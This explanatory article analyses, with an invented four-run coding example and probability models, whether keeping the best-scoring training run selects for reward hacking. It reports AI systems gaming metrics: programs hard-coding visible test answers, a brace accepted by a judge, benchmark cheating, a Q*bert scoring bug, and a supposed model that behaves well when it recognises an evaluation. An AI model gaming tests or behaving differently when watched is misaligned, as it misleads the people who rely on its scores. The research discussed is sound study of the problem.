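# Does keeping the best-scoring training run select for metric gaming?

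## Runs, scores and intended behaviour

Training a neural network involves chance, so two runs with the same code, data and settings can produce models that behave differently. Developers therefore often train several models and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection. This works well when the score tracks what the developers want. But most scores are imperfect measures, and a model can sometimes raise its score in ways that have little to do with the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or metric gaming. If only some runs produce models that do this, choosing by score may favour those runs. How often that happens depends on the score, the number of runs and how the runs come to differ.

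### Four runs of a coding model

Suppose a company wants a model that writes correct programs. It trains the same language model in four separate runs, using reinforcement learning. In each run, the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Every task comes with a few example tests that the model can see. The company also has a larger set of hidden tests, which it doesn't use for training or for choosing between the runs. The figures in this example are invented.

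| Run | Tasks passed, visible tests | Tasks passed, hidden tests | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| B | 74% | 69% | 5 points |
| C | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
| D | 93% | 31% | 62 points |

Run D scores highest on the visible tests. Its programs check whether the input is one of the visible examples and, if so, return the expected answer. They mostly fail on other inputs. A company that looked only at the visible tests would keep D and discard C, the model that solves the most tasks.

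A run is one complete training, from starting model to final model. The four runs share every setting except the seed, a number that fixes a run's random choices. The training reward drives the weight updates within a run, and the company uses the selection score to compare runs. Here both come from the visible tests, but a company could train on one set of tests and select by another. Intended performance is how well the model does what its developers wanted, which nobody observes directly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats it as an idealisation that independent tests or expert review can only approximate. In this case, the hidden tests provide that approximation.

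An exploit is a behaviour that raises the score without doing the intended task, and an exploit run is one whose final model relies mainly on an exploit. The score gap is the selection score minus intended performance, with both on the same scale. Other runs can have a gap too. Runs A, B and C each score 5 or 6 points lower on the hidden tests because the few visible examples are easier to pass.

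Run D has real counterparts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on 950 programming problems. The prompts included example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing those tests alone. One program, written for a grid-colouring problem, returns stored numbers for three grid sizes and zero for every other grid.

### Why identical settings give different runs

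A model trained from scratch starts from random weights and sees its data in a random order. Varying either one alone produces nearly as much spread in final loss, a measure of prediction error, as varying both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this spread for language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources were independent and their variances added, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Each group had only five models, so the estimates are rough, but the pattern suggests that a small disturbance almost anywhere in training will produce most of the spread.

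The disturbance can be very small. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a language model on an arithmetic puzzle and recorded how often it admitted that a failed answer had failed, which did not affect the reward. They kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how the hardware split each batch into pieces, which alters the updates only through rounding. Across six configurations, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 33% and 46%.

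Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop, because the model generates its own training data. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that GRPO reinforces the answers the model samples. An exploit that the model could produce but hasn't yet produced gets no reinforcement.

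Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem that is too hard for it to solve honestly. If one attempt hard-codes the visible answers, it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the hard-coded attempt has a weight of roughly +3.9 in the update and each of the others has about −0.26. If no attempt hard-codes the answers, all the rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing to the update. If the exploit appears once in 1,000 attempts on average and each batch has 256 attempts, about 23% of runs from the same starting model (1 − 0.999^256) would produce it at the first step. In those runs, the exploit becomes more likely at the next step, which gives the algorithm more copies to reinforce.

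Deng and colleagues built a simulator based on this loop. It repeatedly draws behaviours from the current probabilities and updates the probabilities according to what it drew. In their real training runs, how often a model hacked before training did not by itself determine when hacking took over, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached that point at different steps.

Early luck may also steer a run away from an exploit. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a plausible case in which a model is penalised a few times for an exploit early on and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned reward. Chance later in training can matter too. In eight tests, Feng and colleagues restored a saved state from halfway through training and continued from it ten times, changing only the later random sampling. The final rates of admitting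 failure ranged from 11% to 88% in the widest test, but the typical spread was much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Admitting failure earned no reward in these experiments, so nothing kept its rate from drifting. An exploit does earn reward once a run finds it, so in long runs chance may affect when it takes hold more than whether it does. Still, runs with identical settings can end quite differently. In *hacktrace* (2026), some seeds ended up hacking, some ended up honest and some collapsed.

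### Training pressure and selection pressure

Training pushes each run towards whatever earns reward, and it can turn a behaviour that was very rare at the start into the usual one. Selection compares finished or half-finished runs and keeps some of them, without changing the models. If none of the four runs had learned to special-case the tests, no selection rule could have produced run D.

Selection can favour metric gaming even if the model doesn't intend it. Wahi observes that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate an evaluator's mistakes, whether or not anything in the process represents those mistakes. Wahi is discussing the choice among a single model's outputs, but the point also applies to training runs because it depends only on keeping the highest score.

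*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example of how much the results can differ between training models to pass a test and using the test only to select them. Suppose 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, meaning that they pursue what the developer wants, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains each model to pass the test, and passing is easy to fake, misaligned models mostly learn to pass while staying misaligned, so the share of aligned models among those that pass probably stays near 10%. If the developer instead runs the test only at the end, discards models that fail and trains new ones, then 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100, so the share is 50%. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% figure is a judgement about what training would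 do.

Selection helps in that example because good models pass more often than bad ones. In the coding case, exploit runs pass the visible tests more often than honest runs do, so by the same arithmetic selection raises the share of exploit runs.

In practice, as the example's author concedes, developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next rather than drawing models at random until one passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, objects that training and validation signals aren't cleanly separate, since an ordinary training objective already contains many partial proxies for alignment. In the coding case, for example, the visible tests serve as both reward and selection score. Population-based training alternates between selection and training within a single process, as weaker runs copy the weights of stronger ones and then continue learning.

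### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which have different implications for choosing among runs.

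Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals the goal plus random error, the top-scoring runs tend to have lucky errors as well as real merit. For example, one may happen to have done well on the particular problems in the test set. Such a run is still better than average in expectation, but not as good as it looks.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range no longer holds at extreme values. Among runs A, B and C, those with higher visible scores also have higher hidden scores. But perhaps no run that behaves as intended can score above 90%, in which case a score of 93% is evidence of special-casing.

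Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and choosing between finished runs does not intervene on either. It arises when developers act on the score between runs, for example by filling the next run's training data with problems formatted like the tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more loosely, to include a case where long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long, so selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. But the paper expects this to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise hold that a causal mistake under selection alone produces regressional or extremal effects.

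Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and anticipates how the selection will be made. Examples would be a model that recognised an evaluation and behaved in whatever way would get it kept, or a team that tuned its runs to win an internal comparison. This is the only kind of Goodhart effect that involves anything like intent. Run D doesn't require intent. For the company choosing among runs, it is a case of extremal Goodhart, however the exploit arose during training.

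### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea precisely. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π (here, a trained model) and J_true(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

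Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Runs C and D are such a pair, because moving from C to D raises the proxy from 78 to 93 and lowers the true reward from 72 to 31. The definition doesn't depend on how the search gets from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search that yields candidates and tends towards higher proxy reward, which includes choosing among runs.

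Whether two rewards can be unhackable depends on the set of policies considered. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, over all policies that may act at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. But for any finite set of policies, at least one non-trivial unhackable pair exists. Best-of-n selection chooses from a finite set. When the pool contains only A, B and C, the visible and hidden tests rank the runs the same way, so choosing by score does no harm until D is added. One therefore can't tell whether a score is safe to choose by without knowing what sort of runs training produces.

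A hackable pair shows only that a bad step exists, and a search may never take it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised imperfect proxies increasingly strongly in small artificial environments such as grid worlds. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This counts against the idea that optimising an imperfect proxy must eventually lower true reward. The percentage itself depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for language models.

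### Three claims

The claim that choosing the best-scoring run selects for gaming may mean any of three things. In each case, the natural comparison is with a run picked at random from the same pool.

On the mildest reading, selecting for metric gaming means keeping exploit runs more often. In the coding case, a randomly chosen run has a one in four chance of being an exploit run, and the top scorer is one. On a second reading, it means widening the score gap, which averages 19.5 points over the four runs and is 62 points for the winner. On a third, it means worsening intended performance. The average run passes 59.5% of tasks on the hidden tests, and the winner passes 31%.

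The best-scoring run can have an unusually large gap between its visible and hidden scores even when no run games the metric. Suppose four runs, none of which exploits the tests, would each pass 70% of tasks on the hidden tests, and luck spreads their visible scores over 68%, 70%, 71% and 75%. The winner's gap is 5 points against an average of 1, but the company loses nothing by choosing it because all four runs do equally well on the hidden tests. The harm from selection also depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a score that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors do little damage. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, then a higher score can go with a worse result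 among the very highest scores.

The top run's selection score is never below the average, so if selection lowers intended performance, it must also widen the gap between selection score and intended performance. But selection can widen the gap without lowering intended performance, and either effect can occur without an exploit. A count of exploit runs or a wide gap is therefore not enough to show that selection has made the chosen model worse at its task. Showing that requires an independent measure, such as the hidden tests, for the rejected runs as well as the selected one.

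## The chance that the top run is an exploit run

If we know how common exploit runs are and how they score, we can calculate the chance that best-of-n selection keeps one. Suppose each run independently has probability p of becoming an exploit run, and call all other runs honest. Exploit scores come from one distribution and honest scores from another. If several runs tie for the top score, the developer picks one of them at random. A run picked at random from the whole pool is an exploit run with probability p, so selection favours exploit runs if the run it keeps is an exploit run with probability greater than p. The percentages below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured. Unless stated otherwise, p is 5%.

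### Two runs

Let w be the probability that an exploit run outranks an honest run, counting a tie as half. A developer who trains two runs can end up with an exploit run in two ways. Either both runs are exploit runs, which has probability p², or exactly one is, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and it wins. The total is

P = p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

Subtracting p gives

P − p = p(1 − p)(2w − 1),

which is positive exactly when w is greater than 1/2. The threshold is the same whether exploit runs are rare or common. If w is 0.9, selection between two runs raises the exploit share from 5% to 8.8%. If w is 0.3, it lowers the share to 3.1%.

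An exploit doesn't always raise a run's score enough to put w above 1/2. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable hacks in text games and found that hacking clearly raised a model's win rate in some games but barely raised it in others.

Whether an exploit run scores highest also depends on how hard the task is to do honestly. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, language models judged answers to maths problems, and one judge accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems. A run that had learned to answer everything with a brace would score about 63% with that judge. Before reinforcement learning, the model being trained solved about 17% of a hard set of problems and 76% of an easy set, so the brace run would score higher than an honest run at that level on the hard set but lower on the easy set. Honest runs also improve during training,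 so the exploit run's score should be compared with their final accuracy.

### An exploit that always wins

With more than two runs, the simplest assumption is that every exploit run outranks every honest run. The winner is then honest only if all n runs are honest, so the probability of keeping an exploit run is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This chance is 40% for 10 runs, 92% for 50 and 99% for 100. It passes 50% at 14 runs. For small p, reaching 50% takes about 0.7/p runs, or about 69 for an exploit that appears in 1% of runs.

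Something close to this happened in the Atari game Q\*bert. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained game-playing networks with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's weights and averages the best-scoring variants. They did three training runs per game. One Q\*bert network found a bug. After completing the first level, it hopped around apparently at random, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million without the game advancing to the next level. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the previous record was around 24,000.

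The three Q\*bert runs had average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The bug almost certainly explains the top one. The exploit worked in eight of that run's 30 evaluation games, and eight scores of nearly a million averaged over 30 games give about that figure. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues had ranked the runs on a single game each, the exploit would have had only about a 27% chance of working. Over ten games, the chance of at least one success is about 96%, and one success is enough to put the run's average far above the other two. Measuring the score more carefully, by averaging over more games, therefore makes the exploit run more likely to rank first.

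### An exploit that a few honest runs beat

Some exploits earn roughly the same score wherever they appear. The brace is an example, since its score is simply the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. (Longer training can change this. In several runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the first exploit to take hold later gave way to one that the judge accepted more often.)

Suppose that an exploit earns a fixed score, that a share q of honest runs beat that score, and that no honest run ties with it. A run drawn from the whole pool is an honest run that beats the exploit with probability a = (1 − p)q. For an exploit run to win, the pool must contain at least one exploit run and no run that beats it. The probability that no run beats the exploit is (1 − a)^n. The probability that no run beats it and no run uses it either is (1 − a − p)^n. The chance of keeping an exploit run is the difference:

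P = (1 − a)^n − (1 − a − p)^n.

When q is 2%, the chance that the top run is an exploit run is 5% for one run, 34% for 10, 45% for 25, 36% for 50 and 2% for 200. The chance rises at first because exploit runs make up 5% of the pool and honest runs that can beat them only 1.9%, so a small pool is more likely to contain an exploit run than an honest run that can beat it. The chance then falls because one such honest run is enough to win, and a large pool nearly always has one. With 157 or more runs, the top run is less likely than a randomly picked run to be an exploit run.

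Whether a developer can do enough runs to reach that point depends on q. If only 0.1% of honest runs beat the exploit, the chance of keeping an exploit run doesn't fall back below 5% until there are about 3,150 runs. Few developers could afford that many for a large model, so for most the result would look much like the case in which the exploit always wins.

A worse exploit can also displace the first one. The same arithmetic applies to Wahi's five-item example of choosing among a model's outputs. One poor output has a probability of 3.5%, a score of 0.92 and a true value of 0.40. An even worse one has a probability of 0.5%, a score of 1.00 and a true value of 0.10. Best-of-n selection returns the first output 65% of the time with 50 draws, and the second 92% of the time with 500 draws. A developer who saw a familiar exploit disappear as the number of runs grew would still need to check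 what had replaced it.

### Why only the upper tails matter in a large pool

These cases are all instances of one formula. Let F_H(s) be the probability that an honest run scores below s, and F_E(s) the same for an exploit run. For a run of unknown kind, the probability is

F(s) = (1 − p)F_H(s) + pF_E(s).

All n runs score below s with probability F(s)^n. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, start from the same identity in studying how to report the best result of a search over training settings. For an exploit run to win with score s, one run must be an exploit run with that score, and the other n − 1 must score lower. Any of the n runs could be the winner. If ties never happen and exploit scores have density f_E, then

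P = n p ∫ f_E(s) F(s)^(n−1) ds.

Setting n to 2 gives the formula for two runs. When n is large, F(s)^(n−1) is close to zero except at scores that hardly any run exceeds. The chance that the top run is an exploit run then depends almost entirely on how many of the very highest scores belong to exploit runs, even if exploit runs score worse on average.

For example, suppose honest scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, while exploit scores have a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because the exploit works very well in some runs and badly in others. An exploit run beats an honest one only 33% of the time, so keeping the better of two runs lowers the chance of getting an exploit run from 5% to 3.4%. But exploit runs make up 13% of the runs that score above 80, 47% of those above 85 and 91% of those above 90. The top run in a very large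 pool would therefore probably be an exploit run, though only about one run in 2,900 scores above 90.

Fox and Hill (2021), in *A Note on Over- and Under-Representation Among Populations with Normally-Distributed Traits*, prove that in any mixture of different normal distributions, almost all values above a high enough threshold come from one distribution. This is the one with the largest variance, regardless of the means, or the one with the highest mean if the variances are equal. So if honest runs vary more than exploit runs, the top run in a large enough pool will probably be honest, even if exploit runs score better on average.

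*Asymptotic Probabilities of Attaining the Maximum in Heterogeneous Gaussian Samples* (Zhang, Miao and Mao, 2026) calculates how the sizes of two normally distributed groups with equal means must grow for both to keep a chance of containing the maximum. If exploit scores have twice the standard deviation of honest ones, the number of honest runs must grow roughly as the fourth power of the number of exploit runs, apart from a logarithmic correction. When p is fixed at 5%, there are about 19 honest runs for each exploit run at any pool size, so the chance that an honest run has the top score approaches zero as the pool grows. But this result describes the limit, and a pool of 20 runs may be far too small for it to apply.

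The conclusion also depends on the scores being normally distributed. With other distributions, more runs don't have to push the exploit share of the winners towards 0% or 100%. Fox and Hill consider two Laplace distributions, whose tails shrink exponentially, more slowly than normal tails. If the two have the same spread and one sits higher by one unit of scale, the ratio between their upper tails settles at e, about 2.7. If an exploit gives that much advantage, the exploit share rises from 5% to about 12.5% and stays there, however many runs the developer trains.

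### Ceilings and ties

Many coding metrics reach their maximum when a program passes all of its tests. A successful hack can therefore get the same score as a correct program, as in the experiments by Deng and colleagues.

A tie between two programs isn't a tie between two runs, though. A run that hacks every problem gets full marks, while an honest run that solves 70% of the problems doesn't. The runs tie only if the honest run also reaches the maximum. Suppose that every exploit run does so and that a share c of honest runs do too. Write b = (1 − p)c for the probability that a run is honest and at the maximum. If the developer picks at random among the top scorers, the chance of keeping an exploit run is

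P = [p / (p + b)] × [1 − (1 − p − b)^n].

The first factor is the share of exploit runs among the runs that reach the maximum, and the second is the chance that any run reaches it. The table compares three situations in which exploit runs make up 5% of the pool.

| Number of runs | Exploit beats every honest run | 2% of honest runs tie with it, the rest lose | 2% of honest runs beat it, the rest lose |
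|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 34% |
| 25 | 72% | 60% | 45% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 72% | 15% |
| 200 | over 99% | 72% | 2% |

These three situations are almost the same when one exploit run competes with one honest run, with w equal to 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98. They still look alike at 10 runs. At 200 runs, the top run is almost certainly an exploit run in the first situation and almost certainly an honest run in the last.

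The tie-breaking rule can matter just as much. When 2% of honest runs reach the maximum score, always choosing an honest run over a tied exploit run would give the figures in the last column, and always choosing the exploit run would give those in the first. Developers are unlikely to favor exploit runs on purpose, but keeping the first run to reach the maximum would come close to doing so if the exploit is quicker to learn than the task.

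If the task is so easy that every honest run reaches the maximum, the score doesn't separate the runs and the exploit share stays at 5%. The Atari game Pong ends when one side has 21 points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three Pong runs with their version of an algorithm from OpenAI, and all three averaged exactly 21. An exploit run could at best have tied with them.

Honest runs may be unable to reach the maximum score. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is an exploit. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. If 5% of a developer's own test problems were accidentally impossible to pass honestly, honest runs could score at most 95%. Any run that scored higher would have exploited some of those problems, and the 100% maximum would not prevent it from beating every honest run.

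Game points usually have no maximum, so an exploit like the one in Q\*bert can score dozens of times as much as any run without an exploit. But some apparently unlimited scores have a hidden limit. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes a fault in the software that runs the games. When the score reaches 1 million, the software sends a reward of −1 million and the total drops back to zero. An agent that played the game Asterix almost perfectly got apparently random scores between 0 and 1 million, so a weaker agent could have ranked above it. The same fault would also make the ranking of an exploit run that earned millions of points unreliable.

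### What one would need to know in a real case

To predict what selection will do, a developer needs p, the upper tails of both score distributions, any limit on the score and the rule for ties. The limit and the rule are easy to look up, but p and the tails are harder to determine. The value of p isn't a fixed property of a model. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, researchers planted exploit answers in the data for initial fine-tuning. Exploitation then took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. It didn't appear in three control runs on hard problems without planted answers. These counts aren't quite estimates of p, because a run qualified once exploit answers had risen by 5 percentage points, which is far less than relying mainly on an exploit.

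The length of training also matters. Deng and colleagues recorded the step at which at least half of a run's attempts were hacks, and found that sampling more attempts per problem could make that step come earlier. Since the step varies between runs, stopping all the runs earlier would leave fewer exploit runs in the pool.

An average of p over different recipes can also mislead. Suppose half of a developer's recipes never produce exploit runs and the other half produce them 10% of the time, for an average of 5%. If an exploit run always gets the top score, the chance of keeping one from 50 runs of a single randomly chosen recipe is about 50%. Treating every run as an independent 5% risk would give 92%, because it ignores that runs of the same recipe share its weaknesses. The 5% figure overstates the risk for the first half of the recipes and understates it for the second.

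The honest scores and p are also not independent, because task difficulty affects both. Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more often as three puzzles were made harder. They tested finished models playing games, not the outcomes of training runs, but the results on hard and easy maths problems are consistent with theirs. Harder tasks also lower honest scores, so fewer honest runs can beat an exploit. Selection is therefore most likely to favour exploits on the tasks where honest progress is slowest.

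A small pilot experiment may not reveal much of this. If p is 5%, 20 runs have a 36% chance of containing no exploit run. The upper tails are even harder to estimate. Tang and colleagues prove that if a sample doesn't include the highest possible score, the distribution estimated from it for the best of n runs becomes almost completely wrong as n and the sample grow. In their simulations with samples of 50 results, 95% confidence intervals for the expected maximum contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

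Suppose again that 2% of honest runs can beat the exploit. A pilot of 50 runs has a 38% chance of containing no such run. A developer who saw that pilot might reasonably conclude that the exploit always wins, and predict that the best of 200 runs would almost certainly be an exploit run, when the true chance would be 2%.

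## How the gap between score and intended performance changes with more runs

The formulas in the last section give the chance that the top run is an exploit run, but not how well that run does the task. To work that out, we write each run's selection score as S = V + E, where V is the run's intended performance and E is its score gap (the error in its score). We measure all three relative to their averages over the pool, so a run picked at random has an expected V of 0.

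### Independent normal errors

Suppose that V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, and the highest of 100 is 2.51, so the winner's expected score is 2.18 with 10 runs and 3.55 with 100. V and E contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winner's expected V and expected gap are therefore both 1.09 with 10 runs and 1.77 with 100.

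Suppose the average run passes 70% of tasks on both measures, and V and E each have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of 10 runs would score 76.5% but really pass 73.3%. The best of 100 would score 80.6% but really pass 75.3%. Going from 10 runs to 100 would widen the gap from 3.3 to 5.3 points, but it would also give the developer a better model.

When scores are noisier, the expected gap and expected V both still rise with more runs, but V makes up a smaller share of the score. The share of a high score that reflects V is the variance of V divided by the variance of the score. If the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of V, that share is a tenth. Going from the best of 10 runs to the best of 100 then raises the expected gap from 4.4 to 7.1 and expected V from 0.49 to 0.79. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same split and points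 out that if this were the only kind of Goodhart effect, true reward would always rise with the proxy.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this growing gap the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

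Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is, on average, estimated at or above its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

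In the simplest example, all the options have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten, although the choice doesn't affect the true value obtained. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. With three options whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With values of −2, 0 and 2, it is 0.21, and the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave the disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

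Errors that all the options share don't contribute to the curse. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is too high on average. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is right on average. Likewise, if a test set is easy for every run, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same.

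Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what the decision maker expected beforehand. In the equal-spread model, this halves the winner's lead over the average. If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change which run wins.

An exploit breaks the assumption that scores are unbiased estimates of intended performance. If a run does well by luck on one set of visible tests, its score will probably drop on new problems. But a run that hard-codes the visible answers will get the same high score however often the developer repeats the visible tests.

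### Heavy-tailed errors

V need not keep rising if the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a result (their Theorem 5) with four conditions:

- V and E are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- E is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If E₁ and E₂ are two independent errors, P(E₁ + E₂ > x) / P(E₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum of two errors is extreme, it is almost always because one of them is.
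- The upper tail of V is much thinner than that of E. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(E > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average V among runs that score at least t returns to the average over all runs as t goes to infinity, so the developer learns nothing about V from a very high score.

If V and E are both standard normal, a run that scores 10 most likely has a value of about 5 for each. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, an error above 10 is only eight times rarer than an error above 5, while a V above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million runs. Nearly all runs that score 10 therefore have an ordinary V and a huge error. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are independent of V and have sufficiently thin tails, and V has no upper limit, the average V of runs above a score threshold grows without limit as the threshold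 rises.

Both theorems concern all runs above a fixed threshold, whereas best-of-n selection keeps only the top-scoring run. The heavy-tail result still holds for the top run when runs are independent. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a run that scored above it, so the runner-up's score acts as the threshold. That score rises without limit as n grows, so the winner's expected V also returns to the average.

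The theorem doesn't give the number of runs this takes. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-n selection with up to 512 draws and several kinds of error. True reward kept rising with normal errors and levelled off with Laplace errors. Student's t errors have heavy tails, which get thicker with fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true reward rose and then fell in all 24 settings. The theory predicts an eventual fall with 30 degrees of freedom as well, but not within 512 draws. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The Laplace and Student's t results correspond to the weak and strong forms respectively.

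*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for sub-Weibull rewards, a class that includes some heavy-tailed distributions, because the highest of n such rewards can grow no faster than a power of log n. This is compatible with the earlier result because it limits how high the winner's score can get, but not how much of that score is error.

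A rare exploit can have a similar effect with far fewer runs. Suppose that 1% of runs in the normal model, regardless of their V, find an exploit that adds 10 to their score. This is the earlier mixture of exploit and honest runs, with a value of V for each run. With 25 runs, the pool usually contains no exploit run, and the winner's expected V is 1.09. With 200 runs, it usually contains one or two, which beat all the others whatever their V, and the winner's expected V drops to 0.59. It recovers to 1.06 with 1,000 runs, because the pool then contains about ten exploit runs, and the highest-scoring one tends to have a high V too. It wouldn't recover if larger pools kept producing larger errors, as they do with heavy tails.

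### Errors that are largest in the weakest runs

With independent errors, selection can waste effort, but on average it doesn't make the winner worse than a randomly chosen run. For that, high errors have to go with low V. Suppose V and E are jointly normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations σ_V and σ_E. The winner's expected V falls as n grows if

ρ < −σ_V / σ_E.

The errors must therefore vary more than V does, and the correlation must be negative enough. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1, E has a standard deviation of 2 and the correlation is −0.8. The best of 10 runs then has an expected score of 2.06 and an expected V of −0.69. The best of 100 runs has an expected score of 3.36 and an expected V of −1.12. The table gives the best-scoring run's expected V in the three cases.

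| Number of runs | Independent normal errors | Same, but 1% of runs gain 10 points | Strong negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.09 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.77 | −1.12 |
| 200 | 1.94 | 0.59 | −1.23 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.06 | −1.45 |

The gap between score and V is wider with 100 runs than with 10 in all three columns, so a developer couldn't tell from a wider gap alone which column applied.

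The four coding runs in the first section meet the condition. Their errors have a standard deviation of 24.5 points, compared with 16.6 for V, and the correlation between the errors and V is −0.99, well below the threshold of −0.68. This is because of run D, since the correlation is positive among A, B and C alone.

We should expect a negative relationship when some runs exploit the score, for two reasons. First, a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a run can have a gap of 62 points only if its true pass rate is 38% or less. Second, once an exploit earns full reward on nearly every attempt, GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from, so the run stops improving at the real task.

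Even an error that is unbiased at every level of V can stop V from growing as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V is standard normal and the score is exact when V lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from runs inside the range, because a large error is much more common than an equally large V. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of V as 0, but it is 1, because a run at the top of the range needs a slightly smaller error to reach any given score. Their point still holds, since V stays bounded however high the score. A test that measured excellent models precisely and mediocre ones poorly could behave like this.

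Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also don't assume that V and the error are independent. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. This conclusion can't hold for every kind of dependence, because normal distributions have light tails, but a strong enough negative correlation turns the gain into a loss. For heavy-tailed errors, they give an example where too much optimisation does harm.

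### Best-of-n selection among a model's answers

Most experiments on best-of-n selection choose among a single model's answers to a prompt rather than among training runs. A reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores the answers, and the highest-scoring one wins. To compare different amounts of selection, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is

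KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

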